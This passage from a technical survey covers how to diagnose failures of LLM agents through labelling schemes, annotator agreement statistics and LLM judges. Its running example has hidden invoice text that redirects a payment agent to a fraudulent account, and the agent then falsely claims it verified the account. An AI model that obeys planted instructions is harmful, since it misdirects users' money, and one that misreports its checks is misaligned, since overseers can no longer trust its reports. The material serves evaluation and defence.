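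One response is to build a new list for each system. *Fantastic Adaptive Taxonomies and How to Use Them* presents ATLAS, a program that derives 15 to 30 failure codes from a system's own records, without any codes written by hand. Such a list can fit one system closely, but its counts would be hard to compare with those from another system.

Recording the different levels separately, as Li and colleagues do, seems better for comparing causes. They give each failure a source (agentic, non-agentic or mixed), a mechanism chosen from 65 types, a stage of the work and the capability involved, such as reasoning or carrying out an action. The repeated search could then have a loop as its visible symptom and the harness as its source without any conflict. This is more work for annotators, who have to make four decisions for each failure. Each failure still receives only one primary stage and capability,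 even if several were involved.

### Testing for injection, hallucination and planning error

Separate fields still need rules for filling them in. People most easily confuse the labels injection, hallucination and planning error, and each has a practical test.

**Injection.** The test is to remove the planted text, leave everything else in the record unchanged, and see whether the agent still takes the same action. Let r be the record up to the suspect action a, and let r′ be the same record without the text. The effect of the text is

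$$P(a \mid r) - P(a \mid r')$$

or how much more likely the action is when the text is present. Estimating it takes several attempts with each record. The comparison should concern the particular action, such as entering a certain account number, since the run as a whole may fail for other reasons.

The investigator also has to remove every copy of the text, because an agent that has summarised it in its notes can keep following it after the original is gone.

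A positive result shows that the action depended on the text, but the text may not have been an injection. If a supplier accidentally printed the wrong account number, deleting that number would also change the payment. Injection requires that someone planted the text and that the agent treated it as an instruction. To check the second condition, one can keep the false number in the document and delete only the wording that tells the agent to use it. If the agent then ignores the number, its earlier use of the number depended on that instruction.

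The test for **hallucination** is whether the agent's claim can be traced to a source in the record. Barke and colleagues use a short checklist, which Raj and colleagues reprint, with three conditions: one can identify the exact claim, the claim is absent from all the evidence available up to that step, and the agent relied on it to choose an action or reach the failing conclusion. The last condition excludes careless wording that had no effect.

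In the strict sense, only a claim with no source at all is a hallucination. A claim that a source supports doesn't count as one, even if the source is false. If the agent had a relevant source but got its contents wrong, the error is better described as a misreading.

An incomplete record can make a sound claim look invented. For example, the harness may have shortened a document after the agent read it, so the investigator needs the input that the model received at that step. A claim that appears in no tool output may also be common knowledge, such as that Paris is in France, rather than a hallucination.

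Claims about the agent's own actions are the easiest to test. If the agent writes that it ran a search, the harness should have a record of the call.

**Planning error.** An investigator can judge a plan without hindsight by cutting the record off at the plan and giving it to a reviewer who does not know how the run ended. The reviewer needs the instruction, the available tools and everything the agent had read by then. If the plan looks adequate to the reviewer, it does not count as a planning error, however badly it turned out.

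*Exploring Autonomous Agents* (2025) examined 104 failed runs and found three common planning problems, which need slightly different versions of the test. In one, the planner divides a task into illogical or unsuitable steps, which a reviewer can usually see in the plan itself. In another, it assigns work that the agents can't do. This is a planning error only if the planner could have known the agents' limits. If the harness described those limits wrongly, the fault is in the harness.

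The remaining problem is a planner that repeats a failed subtask without learning from it. The first attempt may have been sensible, so the reviewer should judge the later plan, which was made after the failure was recorded.

The test is limited in practice because, as Raj and colleagues point out, many commercial models do not expose their full reasoning. The record may therefore contain a plan without the considerations behind it. If the plan lacks a check, the check may never have come up in the model's reasoning, or it may have come up and been rejected. The plan would be inadequate either way, but the developer might repair it differently.

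### The tests applied to the payment

Suppose the hidden text in the invoice tells the agent to ignore the printed bank account and use another. The investigator deletes this text and reruns the agent from just before it read the invoice. At step 9, the agent now copies the printed account, which is the supplier's real one, so the injection test is positive.

At step 10, the agent claims to have verified the account. The record contains no lookup, and no document shows that anyone else had checked it. The agent relied on the claim when it made the payment, so the hallucination test is positive too. The account number was false, but it is not a hallucination under this test because the agent took it from the invoice.

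For the planning test, a reviewer sees the record only up to step 3. The agent is about to send money to an account it will take from a document, and it has a tool for looking up the correct one. Even without knowing about the fraud, the reviewer would probably expect the plan to include a lookup, so this test is also positive.

The three results are compatible because one test checks whether the action depended on planted text, another whether a claim had a source, and the third whether a plan was adequate at the time. A positive result for one label therefore does not rule out the others or show how much each error mattered. Without the planted text, the supplier would have received the money, even though the agent would still have planned badly and might still have claimed a verification that never took place.

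If the incident form allows only one cause, the label depends on how root cause is defined. A rule that selects step 3 gives "planning error" and one that selects step 9 gives "injection", so two investigators could agree on every fact in the record and still file different labels.

A more useful form would have one line for each error, giving its step, component and mechanism. For the payment, it would list the model's inadequate plan at step 3, the third party's planted instruction, which the model followed at step 9, the model's unsupported claim at step 10, and the tool's missing account check at step 17. The company could then address each error by requiring a lookup in every payment plan, removing hidden text from invoices, comparing claims of verification with the tool log, and having the payment tool check accounts against the register.

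## Labelling failures by hand and measuring agreement

Automated methods are scored against human labels, so disagreement between labellers affects how to interpret the scores. A method with an exact-step accuracy of 30% picks the same step as the human label in 30% of failures. If a second person would often have chosen a different step, that score partly reflects the quality of the labels.

### From guideline to final label

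Researchers usually start an annotation project with a guideline, train annotators on practice runs, collect independent labels from them, and then settle the disagreements.

The guideline turns a definition of root cause into instructions for awkward cases. For Who&When, Zhang and colleagues told annotators to choose the agent first and then one of that agent's steps, to prefer an agent that made a mistake over one that only did redundant work, and to number the steps from 0. The numbering rule is easy to overlook, but an annotator who counted from 1 would disagree with everyone else about the step number on every run.

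During calibration, annotators label the same practice runs and compare their answers. For LongRCA Bench, Zhang, Feng and colleagues calibrated 22 master's and doctoral students on 100 runs. They kept the same definition of root cause and worked on how the students searched long records and noted evidence. Pairs of students named the same step in 24.7% of comparisons during calibration and 40.3% in the main stage. The two stages used different runs, so training may not explain the whole rise.

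Annotators then work without seeing one another's answers. *Repair or Resample?* (Luan, Yu et al., 2026) presents SymFail, a dataset of 536 failed runs by three multi-agent systems on web tasks. Three annotators labelled every run. Each chose all the symptom categories that applied, one primary category, and one recorded event, called a node. The node had to be the earliest point where the record showed an actionable error that led to the failure.

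In adjudication, someone decides the final label. For SymFail, a fourth annotator did this after reading the whole record and the three earlier answers, and could overrule all of them. The first three agreed on every part of the label in 210 runs, and the fourth changed 23 of these. Where two agreed against one, the fourth kept the majority's answer in 124 runs, took the minority's in 48 and wrote a new one in 42. In 100 of the 536 runs, the final label did not fully match any of the three originals.

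Zhang and colleagues labelled the failures in Who&When in three rounds. In the first, three experts divided the failure logs equally. For each log, one expert named the agent and step responsible for the failure, gave a reason, and marked the label as certain or uncertain. In the second round, the experts discussed the uncertain labels until they all agreed, rather than taking a majority vote. In the third, each expert checked another's labels, and the group relabelled any log where the checker found a problem.

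Between 15% and 30% of each expert's labels were uncertain. The experts labelled different logs in the first round, so the design cannot show how often two of them would have agreed independently across the whole dataset.

Labelling the 184 failures took the three experts 30.9, 30.2 and 23.2 hours, or about 27 minutes per failure, although 126 of the logs had no more than ten entries. Annotators also have to check things outside the log. For example, if an agent failed to find a fact on a website, the annotator has to visit the site to learn whether the fact was there.

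Annotators for LongRCA Bench typically spent 30 to 40 minutes on each run, and the runs had a median of 145 steps. A language model gave them factual summaries of each part of the record, with no judgement about the cause. Without the summaries, they would probably have needed much longer.

### Agreement beyond chance

The simplest measure is raw agreement, the share of items to which two people gave the same label. It can be high for an uninteresting reason: if both annotators call nearly everything a planning error, they will agree on most failures without reading them. Cohen's kappa, for two annotators, subtracts the agreement expected by chance:

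$$\kappa = \frac{P_o - P_e}{1 - P_e}, \qquad P_e = \sum_k p_k q_k$$

Here P_o is the raw agreement, and p_k and q_k are the shares of items that the first and second annotators assign to category k. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

Suppose two annotators each label the same 100 failures. One attributes 10% to injection, 30% to hallucination and 60% to planning errors. The other's shares are 10%, 40% and 50%. They give the same label to 70 of the failures, so raw agreement is 0.70. If they had assigned labels at random in those proportions, they would have agreed on

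$$0.10 \times 0.10 + 0.30 \times 0.40 + 0.60 \times 0.50 = 0.43$$

of them. Kappa is therefore (0.70 − 0.43) / (1 − 0.43), or about 0.47. The annotators achieved slightly less than half of the agreement that chance left open.

Fleiss' kappa extends the idea to any fixed number of labels per item. It replaces P_o with the average share of annotator pairs that agree on an item and calculates chance agreement from all annotators' pooled labels. In the example, the pooled shares are 10%, 35% and 55%, chance agreement is 0.435, and Fleiss' kappa is 0.469.

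Krippendorff's alpha starts from disagreement:

$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

D_o is the average distance between labels given to the same item, and D_e is the average distance between labels drawn at random from the whole pool. If any two different causes count as equally far apart, alpha in the example is 0.472. All three statistics round to 0.47, so with complete data and a few named categories the choice between them makes little difference. Alpha is more useful when some items have more labels than others, as in LongRCA Bench, or when some disagreements are worse than others.

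Rare categories lower all of these statistics. Suppose two annotators judge whether each of 100 failures involved an injection, and they disagree on ten, giving 90% raw agreement. If each finds injections in half the runs, chance agreement is 0.50 and kappa is 0.80. If each finds them in ten runs, chance agreement rises to 0.82 and kappa falls to 0.44. The lower kappa reflects a real weakness, because the annotators agreed on only five of the 15 runs that either of them had marked as an injection.

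In SymFail, pairs of annotators agreed 79.2% of the time on whether a run belonged in the "repeated or stalled progress" category, but Fleiss' kappa was only 0.374. These two figures imply that the annotators marked the category in about a fifth of runs on average. The final labels include it in 54% of runs, and in 86 runs the fourth annotator added it when none of the other three had.

So a low base rate is only part of the explanation. Luan and colleagues counted repetition only after the record had established that the current plan could not succeed. They allowed one justified retry and did not count retries with new parameters. Annotators could easily disagree about when the record had established that a plan could not succeed.

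The kappa of 0.62 for SymFail's primary category is harder to interpret and warrants some caution, because it seems inconsistent with the other reported figures. Raw pairwise agreement was 89.9%, which implies chance agreement of about 73%. That is possible only if the annotators put at least 73% of their labels in a single category. Yet the largest category holds just 38% of the final labels, and the fourth annotator's reported changes seem too few to explain the difference.

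### Agreement on a step number

Kappa requires a label to mean the same thing for every item. "Hallucination" more or less does, but "step 9" refers to unrelated events in a payment run and a software repair. Luan and colleagues therefore report only raw agreement for nodes. Kappa's correction for chance would be tiny in a long run anyway, since two people choosing at random among 145 steps would pick the same one less than 1% of the time.

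Alpha could handle step numbers by treating the gap between two steps as their distance. But with the usual squared distance, a pair of labels 100 steps apart would count 10,000 times as much as a pair one step apart, so a few runs could determine the result.

Many researchers instead use a tolerance window, counting two labels as agreeing if they are within, say, five steps of each other. With a fixed window, labels are more likely to agree by chance in shorter runs. Two steps chosen at random fall within five steps of each other about 7% of the time in a run of 145 steps, the median for LongRCA Bench, and 80% of the time in a run of ten steps, the median for Who&When.

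A window also ignores what the steps contain. In the invented payment run, the agent copies a false account at step 9 and claims at step 10 to have verified it. Even a one-step window counts a label of step 9 and a label of step 10 as the same answer, although the first error calls for filtering invoices and the second for checking claims against the tool log.

In other cases, a window corrects for an arbitrary division of the record into steps. In LongRCA Bench, the travel-planning agent that misread nightly hotel prices made the mistake for five properties in a single output, which the dataset divides into steps 73 to 77. The label is step 73, but the property the agent eventually chose is in step 74. Someone who marked step 74 would have found the same error.

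Cases like this are a minority. Counting labels within five steps of each other as a match raises agreement in LongRCA Bench only from 40.3% to 50.3%. Of the 185 pairs of labels that named different steps, only 31 were that close. The median gap between two annotators' steps was zero when they blamed the same role and 42 when they blamed different roles. Most of the disagreement therefore seems to come from annotators explaining the failure differently, and less of it from imprecise marking.

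### Why the reported figures differ so much

Two other studies report very high agreement. Fei, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch*, had three experts sort the failures of agents doing scientific research into 45 patterns. Wang, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation*, studied agents that operate phones. Their results are in the table with the others.

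| Study | What people labelled | Agreement | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang, Feng and colleagues (LongRCA Bench) | Responsible role and root step; 310 pairs of labels on 294 runs | 66.1% on role, 40.3% on exact step; 38.1% of pairs more than 20 steps apart | Independent labels, compared before adjudication |
| Luan and colleagues (SymFail) | Symptom category and node; 536 runs, three annotators | Fleiss' kappa 0.62 for primary category, 0.374 for stalled progress; all three chose the same node in 73.9% | Independent labels, compared before adjudication |
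| Zhao and colleagues | Several labels on 1,184 failed coding runs, two annotators | Cohen's kappa 0.78 to 0.94 | Annotators reviewed a model's draft |
| Li and colleagues | Source, type, stage and capability of short failure descriptions | Kappa about 0.3 to 0.4 in the pilot, 0.61 to 0.79 later | Later figures from a blind second annotator, after the rules were final |
| Fei and colleagues | 45 failure patterns; 50 runs, three experts | Kappa 0.85 | Fifth round of labelling and revising the categories |
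| Wang, Gu and colleagues | Why language-model judges had misjudged a run; 30 cases, two raters | Cohen's kappa 0.957 | Categories described observable behaviour |

The highest figure in the table comes from Wang, Gu and colleagues, whose raters labelled why judges had misjudged a run, not why agents had failed. The raters knew whether the judge had wrongly passed or wrongly failed the run, which left them only three or four of the seven categories to choose from. The categories were also concrete, such as relying on the last screenshot and missing earlier evidence. The raters agreed on 29 of 30 cases, but with so few cases the 95% interval for raw agreement runs from roughly 83% to 99%.

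In the same study, annotators agreed 88.4% of the time on whether the agent had succeeded. Successes and failures were nearly balanced, so this corresponds to a kappa of about 0.77. Deciding why a run failed is usually harder than deciding whether it failed, so a reported kappa well above 0.77 for causes is a reason to check how people assigned the labels.

Zhao and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.6 propose every label with supporting evidence. Two annotators then separately read each complete run, checked the evidence and decided on the label. Seeing the same proposal could have made their labels more alike. This effect, called anchoring, can be large.

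Suppose two annotators working alone would choose the same step in 40% of runs, and each would match the draft in 40% as well. If each accepted the draft without much scrutiny in 80% of runs, they would agree in about 78%. The real annotators may have been far more critical, and a draft that points to the right evidence can make people more accurate. Measuring the draft's effect would require a second group to label some of the same runs without it.

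Agreement also rises when researchers measure it after revising the categories. Fei and colleagues' experts labelled their sample, compared results, and then added, merged or clarified categories, for five rounds. Cohen's kappa compares two people, so the 0.85 is presumably an average over pairs of experts. The experts seem to have relabelled the same 50 runs each time, so they had probably already discussed many of the difficult ones. The result shows that three people who developed a taxonomy together can apply it consistently, but a newcomer with only the written definitions would probably apply it less consistently.

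Li and colleagues used a stronger design. They attributed the low agreement in their pilot largely to ambiguous boundaries between categories, so they rewrote the rules and finalized them before the main labelling. A second annotator, trained on separate examples, then labelled 150 failures from GitHub and 80 from research papers without seeing the earlier labels. With 65 failure types to choose from, kappa for failure type was 0.65 on the GitHub failures and 0.72 on those from papers.

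Their boundary rules suggest which distinctions had been unclear. Choosing a bad tool in a plan belongs to the planning stage, while calling the right tool with malformed arguments belongs to execution. Choosing the wrong algorithm is a reasoning failure, but a malformed shell command is an action failure. Without such rules, two people who understood a failure the same way could still label it differently.

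Some boundaries between labels stay vague even with good rules. Fei and colleagues agreed more easily on failures that leave concrete evidence, such as a code file that contradicts the report, than on whether an agent had thought critically enough about its own work. They treat the second group of failure patterns as less reliable.

Removing ambiguous cases raises agreement too. If two annotators agree on 60 of 100 runs and the researchers drop 20 of the disputed ones, agreement rises from 60% to 75% without any label changing. Zhang, Feng and colleagues dropped 60 of the 1,200 runs they reviewed because of unresolved ambiguity, invalid labels or weak evidence. The 294 runs behind their agreement figures all have a final label, so none of them were among those dropped. Agreement on everything the students labelled was probably a little lower.

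The studies also labelled different kinds of material. In SymFail, pairs of annotators chose the same node about 81% of the time, twice the rate for exact steps in LongRCA Bench. But the nodes they marked tend to come very early in the run. When Luan and colleagues replayed the runs up to these nodes to see whether the same failures recurred, they reused only about four recorded events per replay. Li and colleagues' annotators read short descriptions that each contained a single fault, so they never had to search a long record for it.

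For these reasons, the LongRCA Bench figures are probably the best guide to how often trained people agree when they look for one root cause in a long run. The agreement figure for the role is not corrected for chance, but the distribution of the final labels suggests chance agreement of about 30%. Kappa for the role would be roughly 0.5 if the runs with several labels have the same mix of tasks as the rest.

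Even that figure comes from people who shared a guideline and a training period. Investigators from different teams may agree less, as happened when Barke and colleagues relabelled part of Who&When under their own definition.

### One final label or all of them

Most datasets publish one consensus label per failure. A single label gives developers a place to start and makes scoring simple. Adjudication also catches mistakes, because someone who reads all the annotators' reasons can notice that one annotator overlooked a tool result.

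A consensus label does not show how much the annotators disagreed. If half of them chose step 3, half chose step 9 and the adjudicator chose step 9, a method that picks step 3 scores zero, the same as one that picks a step no annotator chose.

Keeping the distribution of labels avoids this. Suppose ten annotators examined the invented payment run, and six chose the copied account at step 9, three the inadequate plan at step 3, and one the false verification at step 10. A method could then score 0.6, 0.3 or 0.1, depending on which step it named. This resembles the multiple valid attributions in *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems*.

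However, a distribution of labels mixes real ambiguity with error. The person who chose step 10 may have had a considered view of responsibility or simply missed the hidden text in the invoice. The votes alone don't show which, but written reasons often do. A sensible compromise is for adjudicators to discard labels that rest on a factual mistake and keep the rest, each with its reason. Luan and colleagues release the initial labels and reasons along with the final ones, so others can examine the disagreements.

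The greater obstacle is the time labelling takes. In the main stage of LongRCA Bench, 747 of 1,041 runs received only one usable label, which is too few to estimate a distribution. Collecting five labels for each of the benchmark's 1,140 runs, at 35 minutes per label, would take more than 3,300 hours.

Whether the expense is worthwhile depends on how people will use the labels. Zhang, Feng and colleagues tested how much the choice of label affects comparisons between diagnostic methods. They picked one person's label at random for each of the 294 runs with several labels, rescored six methods, and repeated this 10,000 times. When the methods were scored on finding the exact step, the same one came first every time, and the full ranking matched the ranking from the final labels in 98.4% of repetitions. With a five-step window, the full rankings matched in only 72.2%. Consensus labels therefore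 seem adequate for comparing methods whose scores are far apart.

A doubtful label on a single failure can't be averaged out across other cases. A company deciding what to change after the misdirected payment would want to know that three of ten reviewers blamed the plan, because requiring a lookup might be cheaper than filtering for hidden text and would also catch an accidental misprint.

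## Using a language model as the judge

Labelling by hand is slow, so researchers have tried asking a language model to diagnose the failure. This judge receives the task, some or all of the trajectory, and instructions on what to return. It may return a verdict on whether the run succeeded, scores for different aspects of the run, or a cause and the step where it occurred. A judge can be reliable at one of these jobs and poor at another.

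### Verdicts and rubric scores

Outcome verdicts are the easiest to check, because a test or a person can usually establish whether the agent completed the task. Judges tend to be lenient. *What is Your Agent's GPA?* (Jia, Huang and colleagues, 2025) cites results from the AgentRewardBench benchmark, where judges often overestimated success and missed details in long records. A judge that relied on the agent's closing report would probably pass the invented payment run.

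Rubric grading, which scores a trajectory on each of a written set of criteria, gives more detail. In the Goal-Plan-Action framework of Jia and colleagues, a separate judge scores each criterion from 0 to 3 and cites the relevant places in the record. The criteria are goal fulfilment, plan quality, choice of tools, adherence to the plan, correct tool calls, logical consistency and efficiency.

In the payment run, the judge for plan quality should mark the agent down for leaving out the register check at step 3. The judge for plan adherence might give full marks, since the agent carried out its inadequate plan. The judge for logical consistency should assess the claim of verification at step 10.

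Jia and colleagues tested the framework on TRAIL, a benchmark of 148 agent records in which experts had marked the errors. The model being tested must locate and classify every error in a record. According to Jia and colleagues, the strongest model in TRAIL's original tests scored about 11%, partly because many records were longer than the models could read at once.

Claude Sonnet 4 served as the judge, reading records shortened by removing duplicated messages. On 59 held-out records of web research containing 281 marked errors, the separate judges together found 267 errors and correctly located 241. A single judge given TRAIL's prompt and a description of the agent system found 154 and located 138. Without the description, it located only 87.

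The separate judges had several chances to mention each error, and their prompts included examples from similar records. The results also don't show how many false alarms the judges raised. The published precision figures seem to cover only the 281 marked errors, so flagging a correct step as an error would not lower them.

A judge's consistency between runs is a poor guide to whether it is right. Jia and colleagues also ran each judge five times on the same records. The efficiency judge was the most consistent, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.93 between runs, but when they grouped the scores into three bands, it matched the human score on only 36% of the test records. The judge for logical consistency varied more, with an alpha of 0.73, and matched the human score on 88%.

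The plan-quality judge was the least stable, and an automatic prompt optimiser raised its alpha from 0.63 to 0.81. The optimiser selected prompts only for lower variation between runs, so it could equally have selected one that made the judge consistently wrong.

A rubric produces a profile of the run and a list of errors. Someone still has to apply a rule for choosing the root cause from that list.

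### Three ways of finding the step

For Who&When, Zhang and colleagues asked a judge directly for the agent and step at fault. They compared three basic procedures.

In the all-at-once procedure, the judge reads the whole log and names an agent and a step. It can connect a late symptom with an early mistake, but it has to pick out one entry from a long text.

In the step-by-step procedure, the judge reads the log one step at a time, checks each step for a mistake before moving on, and stops at the first one it finds. This focuses the judge on each step, but one false alarm ends the search too early. If a judge flags 5% of correct steps as mistakes, it has a 66% chance of reaching an error at step 9 without a false alarm (0.95⁸), and an 8% chance of reaching one at step 50.

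In a binary search, the judge decides which half of the log contains the mistake, discards the other half and repeats until one step is left. The 22-step payment run would need four or five such decisions. If the unknown payee at step 19 led the judge to choose the later half first, it could never return to step 3 or step 9. A judge that made each decision correctly 90% of the time would get five in a row right 59% of the time. A log of 128 steps would need seven decisions, and the judge would get all seven right 48% of the time.

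Zhang and colleagues ran their main experiment in 2025 with GPT-4o, which is now an old model. The dataset's 126 short logs came from automatically assembled teams of agents, and its 58 long logs, with up to 130 steps, came from one hand-built system. The judge saw the correct answer to the task in half of the tests, and the table averages the results with and without it.

| Procedure | Right agent, short logs | Right agent, long logs | Right step, short logs | Right step, long logs |
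|---|---|---|---|---|
| All at once | 52.7% | 54.3% | 13.0% | 4.4% |
| Step by step | 30.6% | 33.6% | 20.4% | 7.9% |
| Binary search | 37.1% | 44.0% | 20.3% | 6.9% |
| Random choice | 29.1% | 12.0% | 19.1% | 4.2% |

The best accuracy at identifying the responsible agent was about 54%, and no basic procedure found the exact step more than 9% of the time on the hand-built system in either condition. On short logs, a judge that read the whole log at once found the right step less often than random choice would, which can only happen if it systematically prefers other steps. One possible reason is that the prompts don't match the annotators' guideline.

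Accuracy fell as the logs grew longer, and on the longest logs all three procedures almost never identified the step that caused the failure. Accuracy fell most steeply for step-by-step judging, as expected if false alarms accumulate.

Zhang and colleagues also scored the judges by counting any answer within five steps of the label as correct. On the long logs, all-at-once judging was correct 43% of the time by this measure, binary search 36% and step-by-step 34%. Two steps chosen at random from logs of these lengths would fall that close together roughly a third of the time, so only all-at-once judging was clearly better than chance at finding the right region.

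Combining whole-log reading with the step-by-step procedure was better at finding the exact step. The judge first read the whole log to choose an agent, then went through only that agent's steps. This found the right step in 12.3% of long logs but used about 149,000 tokens (the word fragments that models process) per log, compared with 17,000 for a single reading. OpenAI's o1, an early reasoning model, found the right step 13.8% of the time with the step-by-step procedure alone.

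### Results with newer judges

Judges from 2026 are much better at the same task. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (Zheng, Wu et al., 2026) tested several on part of Who&When. Claude Opus 5 identified the right step in 50.8% of short logs and 35.7% of long ones, and the right agent in 66.7% of short logs and 82.1% of long ones. GPT-5.6 Terra was slightly better at identifying the step in short logs (52.4%), and Claude Opus 4.8 was slightly better in long ones (39.3%).

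These small differences are weak evidence of which model is best. The percentages imply a test set of 63 short logs and 28 long ones, so each of these two leads amounts to a single log. The 95% interval for Opus 5's step accuracy on long logs runs from roughly 21% to 54%. Even the low end is well above the results of the basic procedures in 2025.

Smaller models still do worse. *ReCast* reports that GPT-5.6 Luna, working step by step, found 32% of the labelled steps in short logs and 19% in long ones. Its results could also vary noticeably between runs. When it read the long logs all at once, it averaged 18.4% over three runs, with a standard deviation of 5.7 points.

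The students who labelled the much longer runs of LongRCA Bench agreed on the exact step in only 40% of comparisons, so an accuracy of 36% against a single human label is less poor than it sounds.

The best procedure seems to depend on the dataset and the judge. On TraceElephant, a set of 220 failed runs collected by Chen and colleagues, all-at-once judging found 28% of the labeled steps and step-by-step judging found 17%, when the judge knew the correct answer. Under their definition, the labeled step is often a missed chance to recover, so step-by-step judging is at a disadvantage because it stops at the first mistake.

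But the definition cannot be the whole explanation. In *ReCast*'s tests on two of the three systems in the same dataset, GPT-5.6 Luna did about twice as well when judging step by step as when judging all at once. Developers choosing between procedures should probably compare them on a few dozen of their own labelled failures.

### What the judge needs to see

Some wrong diagnoses come from an incomplete record. Who&When contains what each agent wrote but leaves out the prompts and messages the agent received. Chen and colleagues examined all 184 failures in the dataset and concluded that in at least 21% of them, a developer could not reliably assign the fault from the outputs alone.

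TraceElephant keeps those inputs, along with metadata such as the agents' configuration and the system's design. To measure their value, Chen and colleagues removed parts of the record and reran the same judge, which could move around the record and retrieve the fields it needed.

| What the judge could see | Right agent | Right step |
|---|---|---|
| Complete record | 66% | 30% |
| No metadata | 57% | 23% |
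| No agent inputs | 56% | 19% |
| Neither | 54% | 17% |

The complete record raised step accuracy by 13 percentage points, a relative increase of 76%. Agent accuracy depended less on the record, perhaps because a judge can often guess from the agents' roles which one was responsible for a failure.

In the payment run, missing inputs could change the kind of error a judge reports. If the record left out the invoice and its hidden text, an unfamiliar account number would appear at step 9 with no source. The judge might reasonably label this a hallucination, and the company would then work on the model's accuracy while leaving the agent open to the same attack.

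Showing the judge the correct answer to the task also helps. In the experiment by Zhang and colleagues, it raised agent accuracy for every procedure on both sets of logs. Step accuracy improved mainly on the short logs, where it rose from 15.3% to 25.5% for the step-by-step procedure. On the long logs, that procedure's step accuracy fell from 8.8% to 7.0%, a difference of about one log. The paper's text describes an improvement in every case, but its table contradicts this.

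Chen and colleagues found a more consistent benefit from knowing the answer. With complete records, it raised average step accuracy for every procedure they tested, for example from 26% to 30% for the judge that could move around the record.

Developers usually have the correct answer when they test on a benchmark, but someone investigating an incident may not. Giving the judge the answer also makes hindsight bias more likely, which matters when the judge has to decide whether a plan was adequate at the time.

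### Calibrating a judge against people

Judges that assign categories of error are sensitive to how the categories are worded. Shi, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index*, describe this in detail. They wanted to know why agents had failed on about 6,000 runs of difficult tasks, far too many to label by hand. Two panels of three people therefore labelled a sample of 182 failures, and the researchers adjusted a judge, Gemini 3.1 Pro, to match. (The main text of the paper gives 200 runs and two annotators, while its appendix describes the panels.)

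Kappa, pooled over all categories, was 0.66 between the two human panels and 0.51 between the judge and the combined human labels. A category counted as present in the combined labels if anyone on either panel had marked it, so the two figures are not strictly comparable.

Reaching 0.51 took 14 rounds of rewording. For the category "agent timeout", a short description gave a kappa of 0.48. A longer version included an instruction to prefer this category over those about the content of the work, but the judge never chose it, so kappa fell to zero. Changes to one category could also affect another. When Shi and colleagues narrowed the definition of a false claim of success, some of those cases moved to "unverified claim".

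The judge's agreement with people, 0.51, was measured on the same 182 failures used to adjust it, so its agreement on new failures is probably lower. A fairer test would set aside part of the human sample until the wording was final.

The pooled figure also hides large differences between categories. On the six where the judge did best, its average kappa was 0.61, against 0.71 for the human panels. But it marked "unverified claim" only about a tenth as often as people did. Shi and colleagues reported the less reliable categories together as "others".

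Shi and colleagues' judge worked best when it was given all 12 categories together and chose up to three, rather than answering a separate yes-or-no question about each. Separate judges worked well for Jia and colleagues, but their goal was to catch as many errors as possible, and extra judges help with that. Shi and colleagues wanted the few labels that best explained a failure, and showing the categories side by side made the judge choose between them.

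### Reading the answer from the model's activations

A model's written answer may not use all the relevant information inside it. Zheng and colleagues tested this with seven small open models, ranging from 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. They ran each failed log through a model and recorded its activations, the numbers that the network computes as it reads, at the end of every step. A simple classifier called a linear probe then gave each step a score:

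$$s = w^\top x + b$$

Here x is the step's standardised activations, and the probe learned w and b from logs with a known failing step. The probe predicts that the step with the highest score is the failing one.

The probe beat every prompting method on both sets of logs for all seven models. With Qwen 2.5 7B, the best prompt found 14.3% of steps in short logs and 7.1% in long ones, while the probe found 47.6% and 28.6%. On short logs, the probe on this small model was nearly as accurate as Claude Opus 5's written answers.

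Zheng and colleagues conclude that the models contain the answer but do not output it. However, the comparison is uneven because the probe was trained on labelled examples and the prompted models were given none. The probe may have learned some of the annotators' habits, such as which kinds of step they tend to mark. A simple preference for early steps cannot explain the result, since *ReCast* reports that always choosing the first step finds only 16% of the labels in short logs and 2% in long ones.

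Zheng and colleagues also tried to bring the hidden information into the written answer. They worked with attention heads, the parts of the network that select which earlier text to draw on. They identified heads that tended to focus on the failing step, then fed those heads' selection into the heads with the most influence on the output. For Qwen 2.5 7B, this raised accuracy from 14.3% to 30.2% on short logs but only from 7.1% to 10.7% on long ones. This method also needed labels to choose the heads.

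*ReCast* provides somewhat stronger evidence, because its training data came from different runs with different labellers. It trained a small network on the activations of a 27-billion-parameter model, and the network found 45% of the labelled steps in Who&When's short logs and 33% in the long ones. The larger model, prompted step by step, found 32% and 17%.

These methods need access to the model's activations, which commercial services generally don't provide. It is also unclear whether the gap would be as large in the strongest current models, whose written answers are much better.

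### When judges write the reference labels

The training labels for *ReCast* came mostly from other judges. GPT-5.5, Gemini 3 Pro Preview and Claude Opus 4.6 each read 1,496 failed runs and named a root-cause step. Their valid answers were unanimous in 766 runs, and two of three agreed in another 346. People reviewed the remaining 384.

Unanimity is weaker evidence than it appears, because judges can make the same mistake. The three *ReCast* judges were unanimous in 51% of runs, which came from the same kinds of system as the Who&When logs. Opus 4.8, a newer model than any of the three, matched the human label in 46% of short Who&When logs and 39% of long ones. Three judges cannot all be right more often than the least accurate of them, so if their accuracy was no better than that of Opus 4.8, at least a tenth of the unanimous labels would differ from the step a person would mark, and possibly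 a quarter or more.

Labels with some errors may still be useful for training, and *ReCast*'s results on Who&When and TraceElephant were measured against human labels. The problem is more serious when judges' labels become the reference in a test, because a new judge can then score well by repeating the older judges' mistakes and lose points for correcting them. This partly affects AFTraj-2K, another dataset used in *ReCast*. Some of its failures contain deliberately inserted errors, so the failing step is known, but language models proposed and verified the labels for the naturally occurring failures.

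Different judges do not always agree. In *BenchTrace* (Huang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Flash annotated 1,821 runs of games, household tasks, shopping and travel planning. Their agreement on the kind of failure, measured by kappa, ranged from 0.23 in a grid-navigation task to 0.64 in shopping.

These figures cover only failures that both models marked as central and placed in largely overlapping ranges of steps. Both models also started from the same rule-based draft, which should have made their answers more alike. Agreement on the complete diagnosis, including which failures mattered and where they occurred, must have been lower.

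A human expert settled the two models' disagreements over central failures. This removes many errors, but not those that both models made. Huang and colleagues then used Claude Sonnet 4.6, which had helped write the reference, to score other models' explanations against it.

A better check is to have people label a random sample that includes cases where the judges all agreed, without showing them the judges' answers. Rerunning the agent with the suspected step corrected can provide evidence that doesn't depend on anyone's interpretation of the record.

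### Correcting a count for the judge's errors

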